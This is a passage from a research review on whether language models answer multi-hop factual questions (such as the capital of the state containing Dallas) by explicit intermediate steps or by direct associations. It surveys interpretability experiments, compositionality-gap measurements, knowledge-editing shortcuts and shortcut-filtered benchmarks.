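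The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model's likeliest answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), as one would expect if the suppression removed the information about which state was meant but not the information that the answer should be a state capital. This test can't distinguish between the two routes, since both start from Dallas.

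The swap is more informative. The researchers ran the model on "the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model's output was "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from four other prompts, three of which were about places outside the United States.

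| Place named in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength relative to normal | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

A remembered link between Dallas and Austin cannot produce "Constantinople". The second hop must have taken its input from the features the researchers inserted, as the stepwise view predicts. Features for places outside the United States had to be inserted much more strongly, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into a mechanism that normally takes a state as its input.

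But these interventions are forceful. The researchers set the Texas features to minus two times their normal activation, rather than just switching them off, and set the replacement features to at least double theirs. The result shows that the two-step path can decide the answer, but not how much of the 98% it supplies without intervention. The direct link's share is also unknown, because the link appears in the graph but none of the reported interventions cuts it while leaving the rest intact.

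### One hundred capitals

The Dallas question might have been a lucky choice. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested a hundred questions of the same form on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The bridge entity was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. Sorting the features of one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so they used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe each feature from the texts that activate it most and then group the descriptions.

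GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers inspected the other three and found that two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, while one had none. Each graph kept only the 40 to 80 most influential features, so the features for the bridge entity were among those that mattered most to the output.

Patel and colleagues then found that switching off one of these groups in Gemma lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised it. They saw the same effects on questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. So a model can form the right bridge entity and still answer wrongly, even when that entity makes the right answer somewhat more likely.

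This is good evidence that the Dallas graph was not a fluke, though the test is weaker than the swap. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to name the groups using only the feature descriptions, but it also saw the whole prompt and Gemma's most likely answers, so it could have inferred Texas from the question about Dallas. Doubling a group's activation doesn't fully check the name either, because strengthening any set of features that supports the answer should increase that support. Replacing one state with another would have tested both the group's influence and its meaning.

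The result also depends on which units researchers use to build the graph. When Patel and colleagues used Gemma's own neurons instead of the artificial features, GPT-5 mini could place only 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of the features. For the question about the state containing Burlington, the Vermont group disappeared. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups were named for an arithmetic mechanism, and most of the others were named for digits or numbers in general. The annotated graphs are thus better at showing that a named place is involved than at showing how the model computes with it, and a mechanism missing from them may still exist in the model.

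### What an active bridge entity leaves open

Capitals are among the easiest facts to combine. Dallas, Texas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model may activate Texas whenever it reads "Dallas", even when the question does not call for the state. Texas would then be present through association, not because the model worked it out in response to the question. The LLaMA-2 tests that kept the song and changed the relation address this worry, because "Superstition" alone should activate Stevie Wonder in both versions. The smallest model's result was weaker in these tests, at 63% compared with 71%, but it stayed above chance.

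When a question's subject and answer often appear together, a model that can answer from association alone, as in the Scarlett Johansson question from Yang and colleagues, may still form the bridge entity. Even if switching off the bridge entity lowers the probability of the right answer, the remaining probability may come from other ways of reaching that answer.

Pruning a graph makes alternatives to the two-step path harder to see. It keeps the features with the most influence, which favors an intermediate entity, such as Texas, that a few strong features can represent. A direct route from Dallas to Austin might consist of many weak associations, each too small to be kept. In arithmetic, many such small contributions are enough to decide the answer. A clear two-step path in a pruned graph is therefore better evidence that the path exists than that nothing else contributes.

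Questions about pictures avoid some of these problems because they don't name the starting point. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on 40 questions about national flags, such as which administrative division contains the capital of the country whose flag appears. The model has to identify the country, then its capital, then the division. Changing only the internal representation of the country could redirect the final answer. The researchers excluded the words of the final answer from what they inserted, so they weren't simply supplying the answer. Changing the representation of the capital as well gave them better control over the final answer, so either the new country didn't fully carry over to the capital, or the model had also used the flag in some other way.

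### Relations stated in the prompt

Testing models on invented facts avoids the problem of familiar pairs. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." and asked how Alice and Carol are related. The 14 kinds of task included family trees, comparisons of age and networks of biological interactions. Models with about 10 billion parameters or more answered reliably. They did as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, though they could not have learned from their training text how those strings were related.

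The researchers wanted to know when the model combines the two relations. It might do so while reading, and have stored that Carol is Alice's granddaughter by the time it reaches "Carol". Or it might store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it. To find out, they recorded the model's internal states at every layer for each word of two different prompts, assembled a "mosaic" from both sets of states, and had the model answer a question from it.

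In the decisive experiment, the second prompt read "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." It ends the same way as the original prompt, but Carol is now Alice's sister. The researchers kept the states for the beginning of the original prompt and replaced the rest with the states for "has daughter Carol" from the second. If the model combines relations while reading, the transplanted states should encode Carol as Alice's sister, and the model should give that answer. If it stores separate links, those states should encode only that Carol is Beth's daughter, and the model should still answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In most tasks and models, the answers were those expected from separate links.

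Qin and colleagues also found that the model represents a person's place in the family separately from the person's name. They took the state for "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, Eve and Fiona and put it where "Beth" first occurs. The model then treated Eve as the daughter of Alice, not Daisy, and as Carol's mother, and still recognised Carol as Alice's granddaughter. The link between the two hops is therefore partly a position in a structure, so methods that search only for the name of a bridge entity could miss it.

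A further experiment suggests an order for the steps that follow the question. Attention finds stored information by matching it against a key, then copies the associated value. The researchers removed names from some keys and values by replacing those keys and values with averages over many prompts with different names. The models still answered well when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but not when names remained only in the earlier values and later keys. This fits a procedure in which the model uses a name to find a place in the structure, follows the links from there, and then retrieves the name at the place it reaches.

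Among experiments where models answer immediately, these give the stepwise view its best support, since the models combine relations between names they have never seen together. They don't show that a model does the same with Dallas, because both links are already in the prompt. A question about Dallas requires the model to retrieve two facts from its parameters, each in a layer early enough for the fact to be useful. The timing also differs, because in "the capital of the state containing Dallas" both relations come before "Dallas", and the model can start on the first hop as soon as it reaches that name.

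Most of the exceptions were in family trees. For some questions the answers shifted towards the relationship in the second prompt, and in a few conditions they matched it closely, as if the model had combined the relations while reading. Qin and colleagues don't know why this happens for only some questions, but they suggest it may reflect a statistical pattern in the training text.

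## Do several routes to the answer run side by side?

Even when a model works out that Dallas is in Texas, other computations may push it towards "Austin" at the same time. In arithmetic, many neurons each raise the right answer's logit a little, and no single neuron determines the answer. Researchers studying multi-hop questions also report parallel processing, but they use the term in three different senses.

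A model may recall Austin directly from Dallas while also reaching it step by step through Texas. Several candidate bridge entities may also pass through the same step. For example, a model that activates Texas strongly and Oklahoma weakly could look up both capitals and score Austin above Oklahoma City. Or many small rules may each raise the scores of certain answers, such as state capitals, places in the South, or names that often appear near "Dallas". Only this third possibility would be the same kind of mechanism as in arithmetic, though all three share some features of a bag of heuristics.

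| What runs in parallel | Does a later step need an intermediate result? | Effect of losing one contributor | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct and a stepwise route | Yes on one route, no on the other | The other route can still supply the answer | Familiar but wrong pairings |
| Several candidate bridge entities | Yes, but it consists of several candidates of varying strength | The remaining candidates gain influence | The capital of the wrong state |
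| Many small rules | No | The answer loses a little support | Answers that fit most of the cues |

### Tasks that show the middle step and tasks that don't

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared 18 two-step tasks. In one, the model translates a word's antonym into Spanish, going from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". In another, it gives the birth year of a film's director, going from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942. Others involve books, landmarks, companies, colours and sums, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then a new input. The researchers didn't name the two relations in the prompts because phrases such as "the birth year of the director of" might make a model more likely to go through the steps.

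Models often failed at these tasks even when they could do each step alone. The rate of such failures, called the compositionality gap, ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks for Llama 3 3B. On four representative tasks, it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Part of the gap may come from trouble recognising the task, since the gap shrank faster with model size when the prompt named the operations.

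Writing out the reasoning first also narrowed the gap. It was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons this way, and 49% for GPT-4o, which answered immediately. For two DeepSeek models, the gap was 31% with written reasoning and 41% without.

To see how Llama 3 3B reached its correct answers within one pass, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer, from the first token of the new input to the last token of the prompt. They recorded where the intermediate result ranked in the vocabulary and took the reciprocal of that rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth scores 0.1. They used the highest score over all layers to measure whether the model had formed the intermediate result.

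The antonym became visible before its Spanish translation in nearly every antonym question, but the director's name became visible before the birth year in almost none of the film questions. Even similar tasks could differ, as whether an intermediate result showed up in the sums depended on whether the model had to add 10 or 100. Across all questions, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and in four other models the share was between 77% and 85%.

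The difference between tasks seems to depend on how the model represents words. Each token has an input vector, which the model starts from, and an output vector, which it uses to score that token as a continuation. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed vector v such that

output vector of the answer ≈ input vector of the question's subject + v

They fitted v on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. Across tasks, the better v fitted, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result, and the quality of the fit accounted for about 65% of the variation in the trace (r² = 0.65). Accuracy was much more weakly related to the trace (r² = 0.22), so neither route was reliably more accurate.

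The link to geometry held in the four other models, with an average r² of 0.66 over all five. But r² fell to 0.30 in Llama 3 3B when the researchers replaced the logit lens with a form of Patchscopes. They think the logit lens may suit intermediate results better. The correlation also covers only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few questions in the other six, and three of the 12 are antonym translations that differ only in language. The geometry is a promising explanation for when a model skips the middle step, but 12 tasks can't establish it as the cause.

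### One route per question, or two at once?

Few scores fall in the middle, but this doesn't show that the model uses only one route on any given question, because the scale exaggerates the divide. Scores from 0.1 up to just under 0.5 cover only places 3 to 10, out of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. An intermediate result in 20th place would get a very low score, even though it would be a strong signal by most standards.

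A high score doesn't rule out a direct route either. The method measures how visible the intermediate result is, but it doesn't measure any direct link from the question to the answer. Both routes could be active on "bogus" even if the logit lens can detect only one.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the visible intermediate results affect the answer. They ran the model on a second word in the antonym-to-German task, took the internal state in which that word's antonym was clearest, and inserted it into the model's run on the antonym-to-Spanish task. The original Spanish answer lost much of its support, and the Spanish translation of the second word's antonym gained some, which means the model does translate the antonym it has formed. But the German translation gained slightly more than the Spanish one, so the inserted state also carried information about the German task or its answer.

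The antonym tasks are thus good evidence for a stepwise route, and the film task suggests a direct one. The lack of an intermediate result is one sign of a bag of heuristics, but it isn't enough to establish one. If a single vector maps any film to its director's birth year, the model is applying one learned association to every film, and the geometry gives no evidence that many rules contribute to the answer.

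### Several candidates pass through one step

The second kind of parallelism keeps the order of the steps but drops the assumption that each step produces one result. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, illustrate it by asking which letter the name of a banana's usual colour begins with. They describe four ways to reach "y":

- The model finds "yellow" and then takes its first letter.
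- It has learned a single association between bananas and the first letter of their colour.
- The words "banana", "color" and "letter" each have a statistical association with "y", and these add up.
- It activates yellow, brown and green to different degrees, then finds the first letters of all three at once.

The third possibility is the closest to a bag of heuristics. Shalev and colleagues argue for the fourth, which they call distributional reasoning. They tested it on four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 6,547 questions of 14 types about the countries where celebrities were born, such as the country's capital or calling code. At each layer, they read the logits of 117 country names, which form a vector A1. A second vector, A2, holds the logits that the last layer gives to the possible final answers. Their hypothesis is that

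A2 = Q2 × A1

where Q2 is a matrix of weights that depends on the second step only. Each row of Q2 belongs to a possible answer and each column to a country, and the same matrix has to work for every celebrity.

If the equation is right, candidates that share an answer reinforce each other. For example, the calling codes of France, Spain and Italy all begin with 3, so a model that is unsure which country is right could still be confident about the first digit. The candidates' small contributions then add up much as they do in arithmetic, though each goes through the same second step.

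The researchers estimated Q2 by linear regression and tested it on held-out questions. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the country logits explained more than half of the variation in the final logits on average (R² above 0.5). R² reached 0.86 for calling codes in Llama-2-13B. In the middle layers, the countries predicted the final answer better on average than the possible answers did. The countries also tended to rank in the same order as their corresponding answers.

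To check that this did not depend on facts about particular people, Shalev and colleagues asked the same types of question about 100 invented people, reusing the matrices they had estimated from real celebrities. Predictions were worse but still informative, with a mean R² above 0.3, and 0.61 for calling codes in Llama-2-13B. They also asked about things that training text rarely covers, such as the colour of a celebrity's favourite fruit. A newly fitted matrix explained 45% of the variation for these questions.

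Because the names are invented, the pattern probably doesn't come from stored pairs of people and answers. A common cause is still possible, since an Italian-sounding name could activate both "Italy" and "Rome" without either one influencing the other. The researchers argue that independent associations would be unlikely to put so many candidates and their answers in the same order. But similar countries tend to have capitals that appear in similar contexts, so separate associations could also produce similar orders. The evidence is all correlational, as Shalev and colleagues acknowledge. A causal test would be to weaken the model's representation of the second-strongest country and check whether only its capital loses support.

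Even if their account is correct, it describes a chain. Like the arithmetic circuit, it has many contributors, but the countries have to come first because the capitals depend on them.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues challenge the idea that models work through the steps in order. They studied questions of two, three and four hops from MQuAKE, a benchmark that records the intermediate facts for each question, and kept those for which a model correctly answered both the full question and each separate fact. That left 1,214 questions for Llama 3 8B and 408 for GPT-J. They then used Patchscopes to look for the first layer at which each entity became readable, both at the last token of the question's subject and at the last token of the whole question.

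If the model works through the hops in order, the first bridge entity should appear at the subject before the final answer appears at the end. The results for Llama 3 8B are:

| Hops | Average first layer for the first bridge entity, at the subject | Average first layer for the final answer, at the end | Questions in which the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
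| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues call the reversed order layer-order inversion. They report no inversion for two-hop questions, which is true on average, but the order was reversed in more than a third of the individual two-hop cases. The percentages cover only questions in which both entities became readable, including 116 four-hop questions.

The effect's trend is more impressive than its size. At four hops, the answer led by 1.4 layers in the unfiltered data. When the researchers removed unreliable readings, the lead shrank to 0.2 or 0.8 layers, depending on the method. In GPT-J, the answer came about four layers after the first bridge entity on average, even in four-hop questions.

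Their explanation, the recall-and-extract account, treats the probability of an answer as a sum over possible paths:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(path | question) × P(answer | path, question)

One route goes through the hops in order, and another recalls the answer directly. The model recalls facts "vertically", as a token passes through the layers, and "horizontally", as later tokens pick up associations from the words before them. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts what is relevant to the answer.

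Liu and colleagues tested whether early recall affects the output. They ran each question once normally and once with random noise added to the subject, then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Copying from early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than copying at the subject did in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3 8B. So information about the subject reaches the end of the question early, and GPT-J relies on it. The test doesn't show that this information is the answer, because the copied activations would also disrupt any other information about the subject that had reached the end of the question.

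Biran and colleagues thought back-patching repaired wrong answers by giving the second hop more layers, while Liu and colleagues think it strengthened early recall of the answer. The repaired answers fit both explanations.

### What an early answer can show

An answer that is readable in layer 4 may be a guess based on the question's wording. If the last hop asks for a continent, for example, there are only a few possible answers, and the model can favour "Europe" before it has identified the country. Patchscopes is also less reliable in early layers, where Liu and colleagues found that its output can name a common country or city by coincidence. Measures based on an entity's first appearance are especially sensitive to these chance matches. Liu and colleagues' filters reduced this problem, and the gap between bridge entity and answer shrank too.

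The bridge entity may also be present before a particular method can read it. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the logit lens with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer typically affects the model's later output. It tested Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open Google model with 34 layers, on Dallas-type questions about cities in the United States and elsewhere. At the city's name, the Jacobian lens typically found the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. The two methods differed by 15 layers on the same vectors, so a lead of one or two layers is weak evidence of which entity the model formed first.

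Zahedi and colleagues also found a case in which the order of appearance suggested a shortcut and an intervention pointed the other way. At the end of the US questions, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases. At the end of the questions about other countries, the capital appeared in the same layer as the country or earlier in 77%, as one would expect if the model had memorised the link between city and capital. The researchers then swapped the country inside the model, at the position of the city's name. They changed the internal state h to

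h′ = h − (h · d₁)d₁ + s |h · d₁| d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of the old and the new country and s sets the strength of the replacement. The middle term removes the old country and the last adds the new one, here at four times the strength. The model then gave the new country's capital in 98% of 40 pairs. For US states, the same swap worked in 92%. Random changes never worked.

If the model were going straight from the city to its capital, changing only the country should have made little difference. The researchers had left most of the city's representation unchanged, and swapping the city's own direction was less effective, at 65% for US cities and 85% for others. The capital's early appearance is therefore a poor indication of how the model reaches its answer. The model may take both steps at the city's name and then pass the country and the capital on together. The swap has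 the same weakness as the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a bridge entity at four times its usual strength may override a direct route that normally contributes. The test also covers only 25 US questions and 30 others that the model could answer.

A bridge entity can also be readable from a copy that the model no longer uses to find the answer. In the Dallas question, Texas also becomes readable at the last token from layer 23. But swapping the state at that position produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of the US pairs, and on the Dallas question it made the model answer "California".

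Early answers also appear when a model writes out its reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma to think step by step and searched for the final answer before the first written step. In two-hop questions that the model answered correctly, the logit lens ranked the answer first somewhere in the prompt in 39% of cases, and the Jacobian lens did so in 43%. In puzzles about putting objects in order, the figures were 7% and 5%, no higher than for a plausible wrong answer. The researchers did not change these early answers, so it is unclear whether the model relied on them or worked the answer out again in writing.

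An early answer counts against the strict claim that entities must become readable in the order of the hops. To show that a direct route contributes, researchers would have to remove the early answer, leave the bridge entity intact, and find that support for the final answer falls.

### Backup paths for a single fact

The effect of removing part of a model is harder to interpret when the model can retrieve the same fact in more than one way. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied single facts such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They searched for the smallest set of layers that has to process her name for the model to answer "German". To test a set, they replaced Merkel's representation in all the other layers with that of Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered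 "German", it didn't need those other layers to process Merkel's name.

Hochman and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 facts in each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The main paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector, and some of them skipped layers. In 80% of cases in Llama and 83% in Qwen, they also found a different path to the same fact, usually longer and ending much deeper in the network. In about a third of cases, they could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other.

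This redundancy resembles the first mark of a bag, since the answer can survive the loss of one contributor. Within a path, however, the layers work in order, and removing any of them breaks that path. The alternative paths also may or may not do anything in an ordinary run. The researchers found them by disabling the usual path and say these alternatives might be unused leftovers from training.

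So if a damaged model still answers a multi-hop question correctly, that is weak evidence that it used a direct route. If researchers remove the layers that usually turn Dallas into Texas and the model still answers "Austin", it may have bypassed Texas or found Texas by another path. To tell which, they would have to check whether Texas still appears in the model's internal state. The same caution applies to the earlier finding that some models could still answer multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first-hop knowledge.

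### Late layers that add without building

In a chain of reasoning steps, later layers must build on earlier ones, whereas a bag of heuristics only needs layers whose outputs add up. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested which description fits by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much each later layer's contribution changed. Their main tests used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems.

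Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, though it affected the next-token prediction about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make important contributions that hardly depend on one another. The logit lens also began to show the model's eventual prediction at around the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the choice of the next token.

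They also asked whether harder questions use more layers. For each layer l, they measured its effect e on later tokens and then calculated a depth score,

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

which is the average layer number weighted by importance. If every extra hop needs the result of the one before, the score should rise with the number of hops. It stayed about the same across the hop counts in MQuAKE, and across the difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers see no sign in this that models break a question down, solve the parts in order and combine the results.

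The second half of these models is the closest thing to a bag of heuristics in the research on multi-hop questions, with many contributions that depend little on each other or on their order. The first half doesn't fit that description, and a model could complete two hops there. In Biran and colleagues' tests of LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity and the answer both became readable, on average, before the middle of the network. The depth score also measures only effects on later tokens, so it can miss a last hop that the model computes at the position where it produces the answer. When Csordás and colleagues examined a two-hop question directly, the results were less clear than for a sum.

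The division into halves isn't universal either. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues could change the answer by replacing the internal state at the city's name as late as layer 24 of 34. In Qwen 3 32B, Csordás and colleagues found that early layers mostly gathered information separately and later layers combined it. They also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. These models did use deeper layers for later steps, so the flat depth score probably reflects what large models learn rather than a limit of the architecture.

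### Neurons that vote on the answer

None of these experiments tests whether many small rules each contribute to the model's choice of answer to a multi-hop question. Testing that requires looking at neurons. Arora and colleagues came closest when they traced 50 questions about state capitals through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the model's five most likely next tokens. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

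Changing the strength of a group of neurons had the effect the group's name suggests in five of the six cases. For example, when the researchers suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named another state's capital. This suggests a step in which the model uses the state to select the capital. A few of the neurons look more like the loose rules models use for arithmetic. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", so neither could pick out Austin on its own.

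One neuron, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had far more influence than any single rule in arithmetic. By changing its strength, Arora and colleagues could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Gemma made the same error without any intervention. Zahedi and colleagues found that when it failed on such questions, it mostly named the state, answering "Florida" for Tampa, or repeated the city. These errors suggest that the second step, from state to capital, was missing, more than that several routes combined to favor the wrong answer. But the neuron affects whether the model names a state or a capital, and many weaker neurons could still determine which capital it names.

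*ACE* (2025), which studies how to change the facts that models use in multi-hop questions, also reports that neurons activate in order. Its "query" neurons respond to the unstated bridge entity, then activate "value" neurons one or two layers later that hold information for the next step. Switching off the 100 strongest query neurons in two layers reduced performance on two-hop questions by 46% and 62%. The number of active value neurons in the three layers concerned fell from 77 to 17, while value neurons elsewhere hardly changed. Many neurons contribute at each step, but they form a chain because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

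In the decisive experiment on arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues used their rules to predict which neurons each sum depends on, then removed those neurons. Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on multi-hop questions. Arora and colleagues explained 23 of 257 neurons, and their threshold excluded any neuron with a smaller contribution. The neurons they left out could include many that each have a weak effect on the answer.

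The experiment is harder to design for facts. Researchers found the arithmetic rules by plotting each neuron's activity against the two numbers, but cities have no such natural order. Researchers would have to propose patterns, such as places in Texas, large southern cities or names that often occur near "Austin", and then check whether neurons follow them. If a bag of heuristics produces the answer, removing the neurons that match a question should gradually weaken support for "Austin", and the remaining neurons should still support it even after researchers replace Texas with California.

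## Does composition survive when memorised associations are ruled out?

A model composes two facts when it uses the answer to one question to answer another. The experiments inside the network suggest that models sometimes do this, but many of those experiments used familiar people and places, for which a model may also have stored a direct association. Another test for composition is to ask questions that no stored association should be able to answer and count how many the model gets right.

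Questions that rule out memorised associations are hard to find. One example from Yang and colleagues asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer "the United States" because it associates the country with the actor's name or because it is a common guess. Johansson was also born in the United States, so a model that mistook the question for one about her birthplace would still get it right.

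### Measuring the gap

Press and colleagues documented the compositionality gap in 2022. As Khandelwal and Pavlick recount, they found it in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. As a formula, the gap is

gap = (questions the model fails although it knows both single facts) / (questions for which it knows both single facts)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower, France, Paris. The model correctly answered all 20 first-hop questions and all 20 second-hop questions, but only 12 of the combined questions, a gap of 40%. With a second wording of the combined questions, it got 14 right and the gap fell to 30%. Its wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

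The gap counts failures, so it doesn't show how the model reached its 12 right answers. If some came from shortcuts, the model composed fewer than 12 pairs. But the gap can also make a model look worse at composing than it is, because a model may answer a single question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) added a check that models knew each fact reliably. This removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the usual check and lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

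### Old answers that survive an edit

If a model relies on the intermediate fact, changing that fact should change the final answer. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, tested this with knowledge editing, which alters a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to one factual question. Suppose researchers edit a model's answer for the host of the next Olympic Games from Japan to France, then ask which continent the Games will take place in. The answer should change to Europe if the model works in steps, but it will still be Asia if the model links "next Olympic Games" directly to "Asia".

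Ju and colleagues used 3,000 chains of two to four hops from MQuAKE. They first counted how often each chain's subject and final answer appear together in Wikipedia. The two appear together at least once for more than two-thirds of the chains, and more than 10,000 times for some. For a question asking where the manufacturer of Fanta has its headquarters, "Fanta" and "Atlanta" appear together 25,834 times. Other pairs never appear together, such as "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump", from a question asking for the head of state of the musician's country of citizenship.

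The researchers then edited facts in GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three editing methods and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. They attributed a failure to a shortcut when the model answered every single-hop question correctly with the new facts but gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. This happened for at least one wording in 15% to 24% of the chains, depending on the model and the method. Chains that failed this way in all three wordings tended to have subjects and answers that appear together more often. More often, in 39% to 58% of the chains, the model answered the single-hop questions correctly but gave a multi-hop answer that was neither the old one nor the new one.

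If the model still gives the old answer after an edit, that doesn't prove a direct link either. Hochman and colleagues found that models can store a fact in more than one way, so an edit may change what the model says about the host but leave a second copy of "Japan" that the model still uses for the longer question.

To test the explanation further, Ju and colleagues switched off the neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers in chains whose subject and answer appeared together more than ten times. In LLaMA-2 7B, this reduced the share of chains in which the model returned the old answer from 29–32% to 21–25%. In GPT-J, the share fell by less than four percentage points. The share of chains with a correct new answer rose by at most 2.7 points, and it fell with one editing method. Suppressing the old answer therefore rarely revealed working two-step reasoning.

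Their neuron-level evidence that models use shortcuts more when they answer immediately is weaker. It is based on the share of neurons important for the single questions that are also important for the combined one. In GPT-J, that share was about 3% both with and without written reasoning. For rarely paired names, the small difference between the two changed direction when the researchers lowered their threshold for calling a neuron important.

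### Questions filtered for shortcuts

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts from the questions instead of the model. Their benchmark, SOCRATES, starts from pairs of facts in Wikidata that models probably know but that texts seldom combine, and leaves out:

- combinations that texts often make, such as a novel and the creator of its main character;
- questions whose answer fits the subject for another reason, as in Johansson's case;
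- subjects whose names give away the bridge entity, such as the University of Washington;
- relations that can have several answers, such as a person's children;
- questions whose subject and answer occur in the same document, under any of their recorded names, in a collection of 4.8 billion documents.

The last rule removes most of the remaining candidates. From about 100,000 questions, 7,232 survived.

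Further exclusions depend on the model. The researchers also asked each model the question with the subject removed, for example which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year "the person" was born. If the model still gave the right answer, they treated the original success as a possible guess and dropped the question. They also dropped answers in which the model listed several candidates or wrote out the intermediate result. They call the remaining success rate latent composability:

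latent composability = (two-hop questions answered correctly) / (two-hop questions for which the model knows both single facts)

On the same questions, this is one minus the compositionality gap.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two with the highest latent composability were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 8.4%, and GPT-4o, at 7.6%. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning, so it had the facts and could combine them in writing. Model size made little difference to immediate answers, with GPT-4o 6.7 points ahead of the smaller GPT-4o mini on questions that both models could be scored on.

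The average combines very different results for different kinds of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o composed 84.5% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, the rates were 5.7% and 6.7%. About 96% of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge, because the co-occurrence filter removed most of the others, so the overall score almost entirely reflects performance on years. The country result is based on at most 166 questions, most of them about universities.

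The researchers built a second set of questions with the same mix of types but without the filters, and scored it without excluding guesses. Latent composability was about three times as high on this set. Pan and colleagues conclude from this difference that much of models' apparent ability to reason is illusory. That fairly describes the average, but the best models still answered more than four-fifths of the filtered country questions.

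A model could have done well on older tests, such as Press and colleagues' celebrity questions, largely from association. Yang and colleagues searched one public training corpus for the subjects and answers in those questions, and found 85% of the pairs together in at least one document. The figure ranged from 21% for questions that asked for the name of a celebrity's country in Urdu to 100% for questions that asked for the country's capital.

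There is also evidence that the bridge entity matters to success on the filtered questions. Using Patchscopes on the open model Mistral 7B, the researchers could read the bridge entity more often in the country questions than in the year questions. This compares groups of questions, so it doesn't establish that the model used the entity on any particular question.

OLMo 7B's developers published all of its training text in order, so Yang and colleagues could check directly that a subject and an answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They followed the model through 557 saved stages of training. In 110 cases it learned both single facts and showed no sign of guessing, and in 13 of those it also answered the two-hop question correctly at some stage. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before it answered the two-hop question, as the stepwise view predicts. So even a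 fairly small model can compose facts it has never seen together, though this one rarely did.

### Facts that researchers made up

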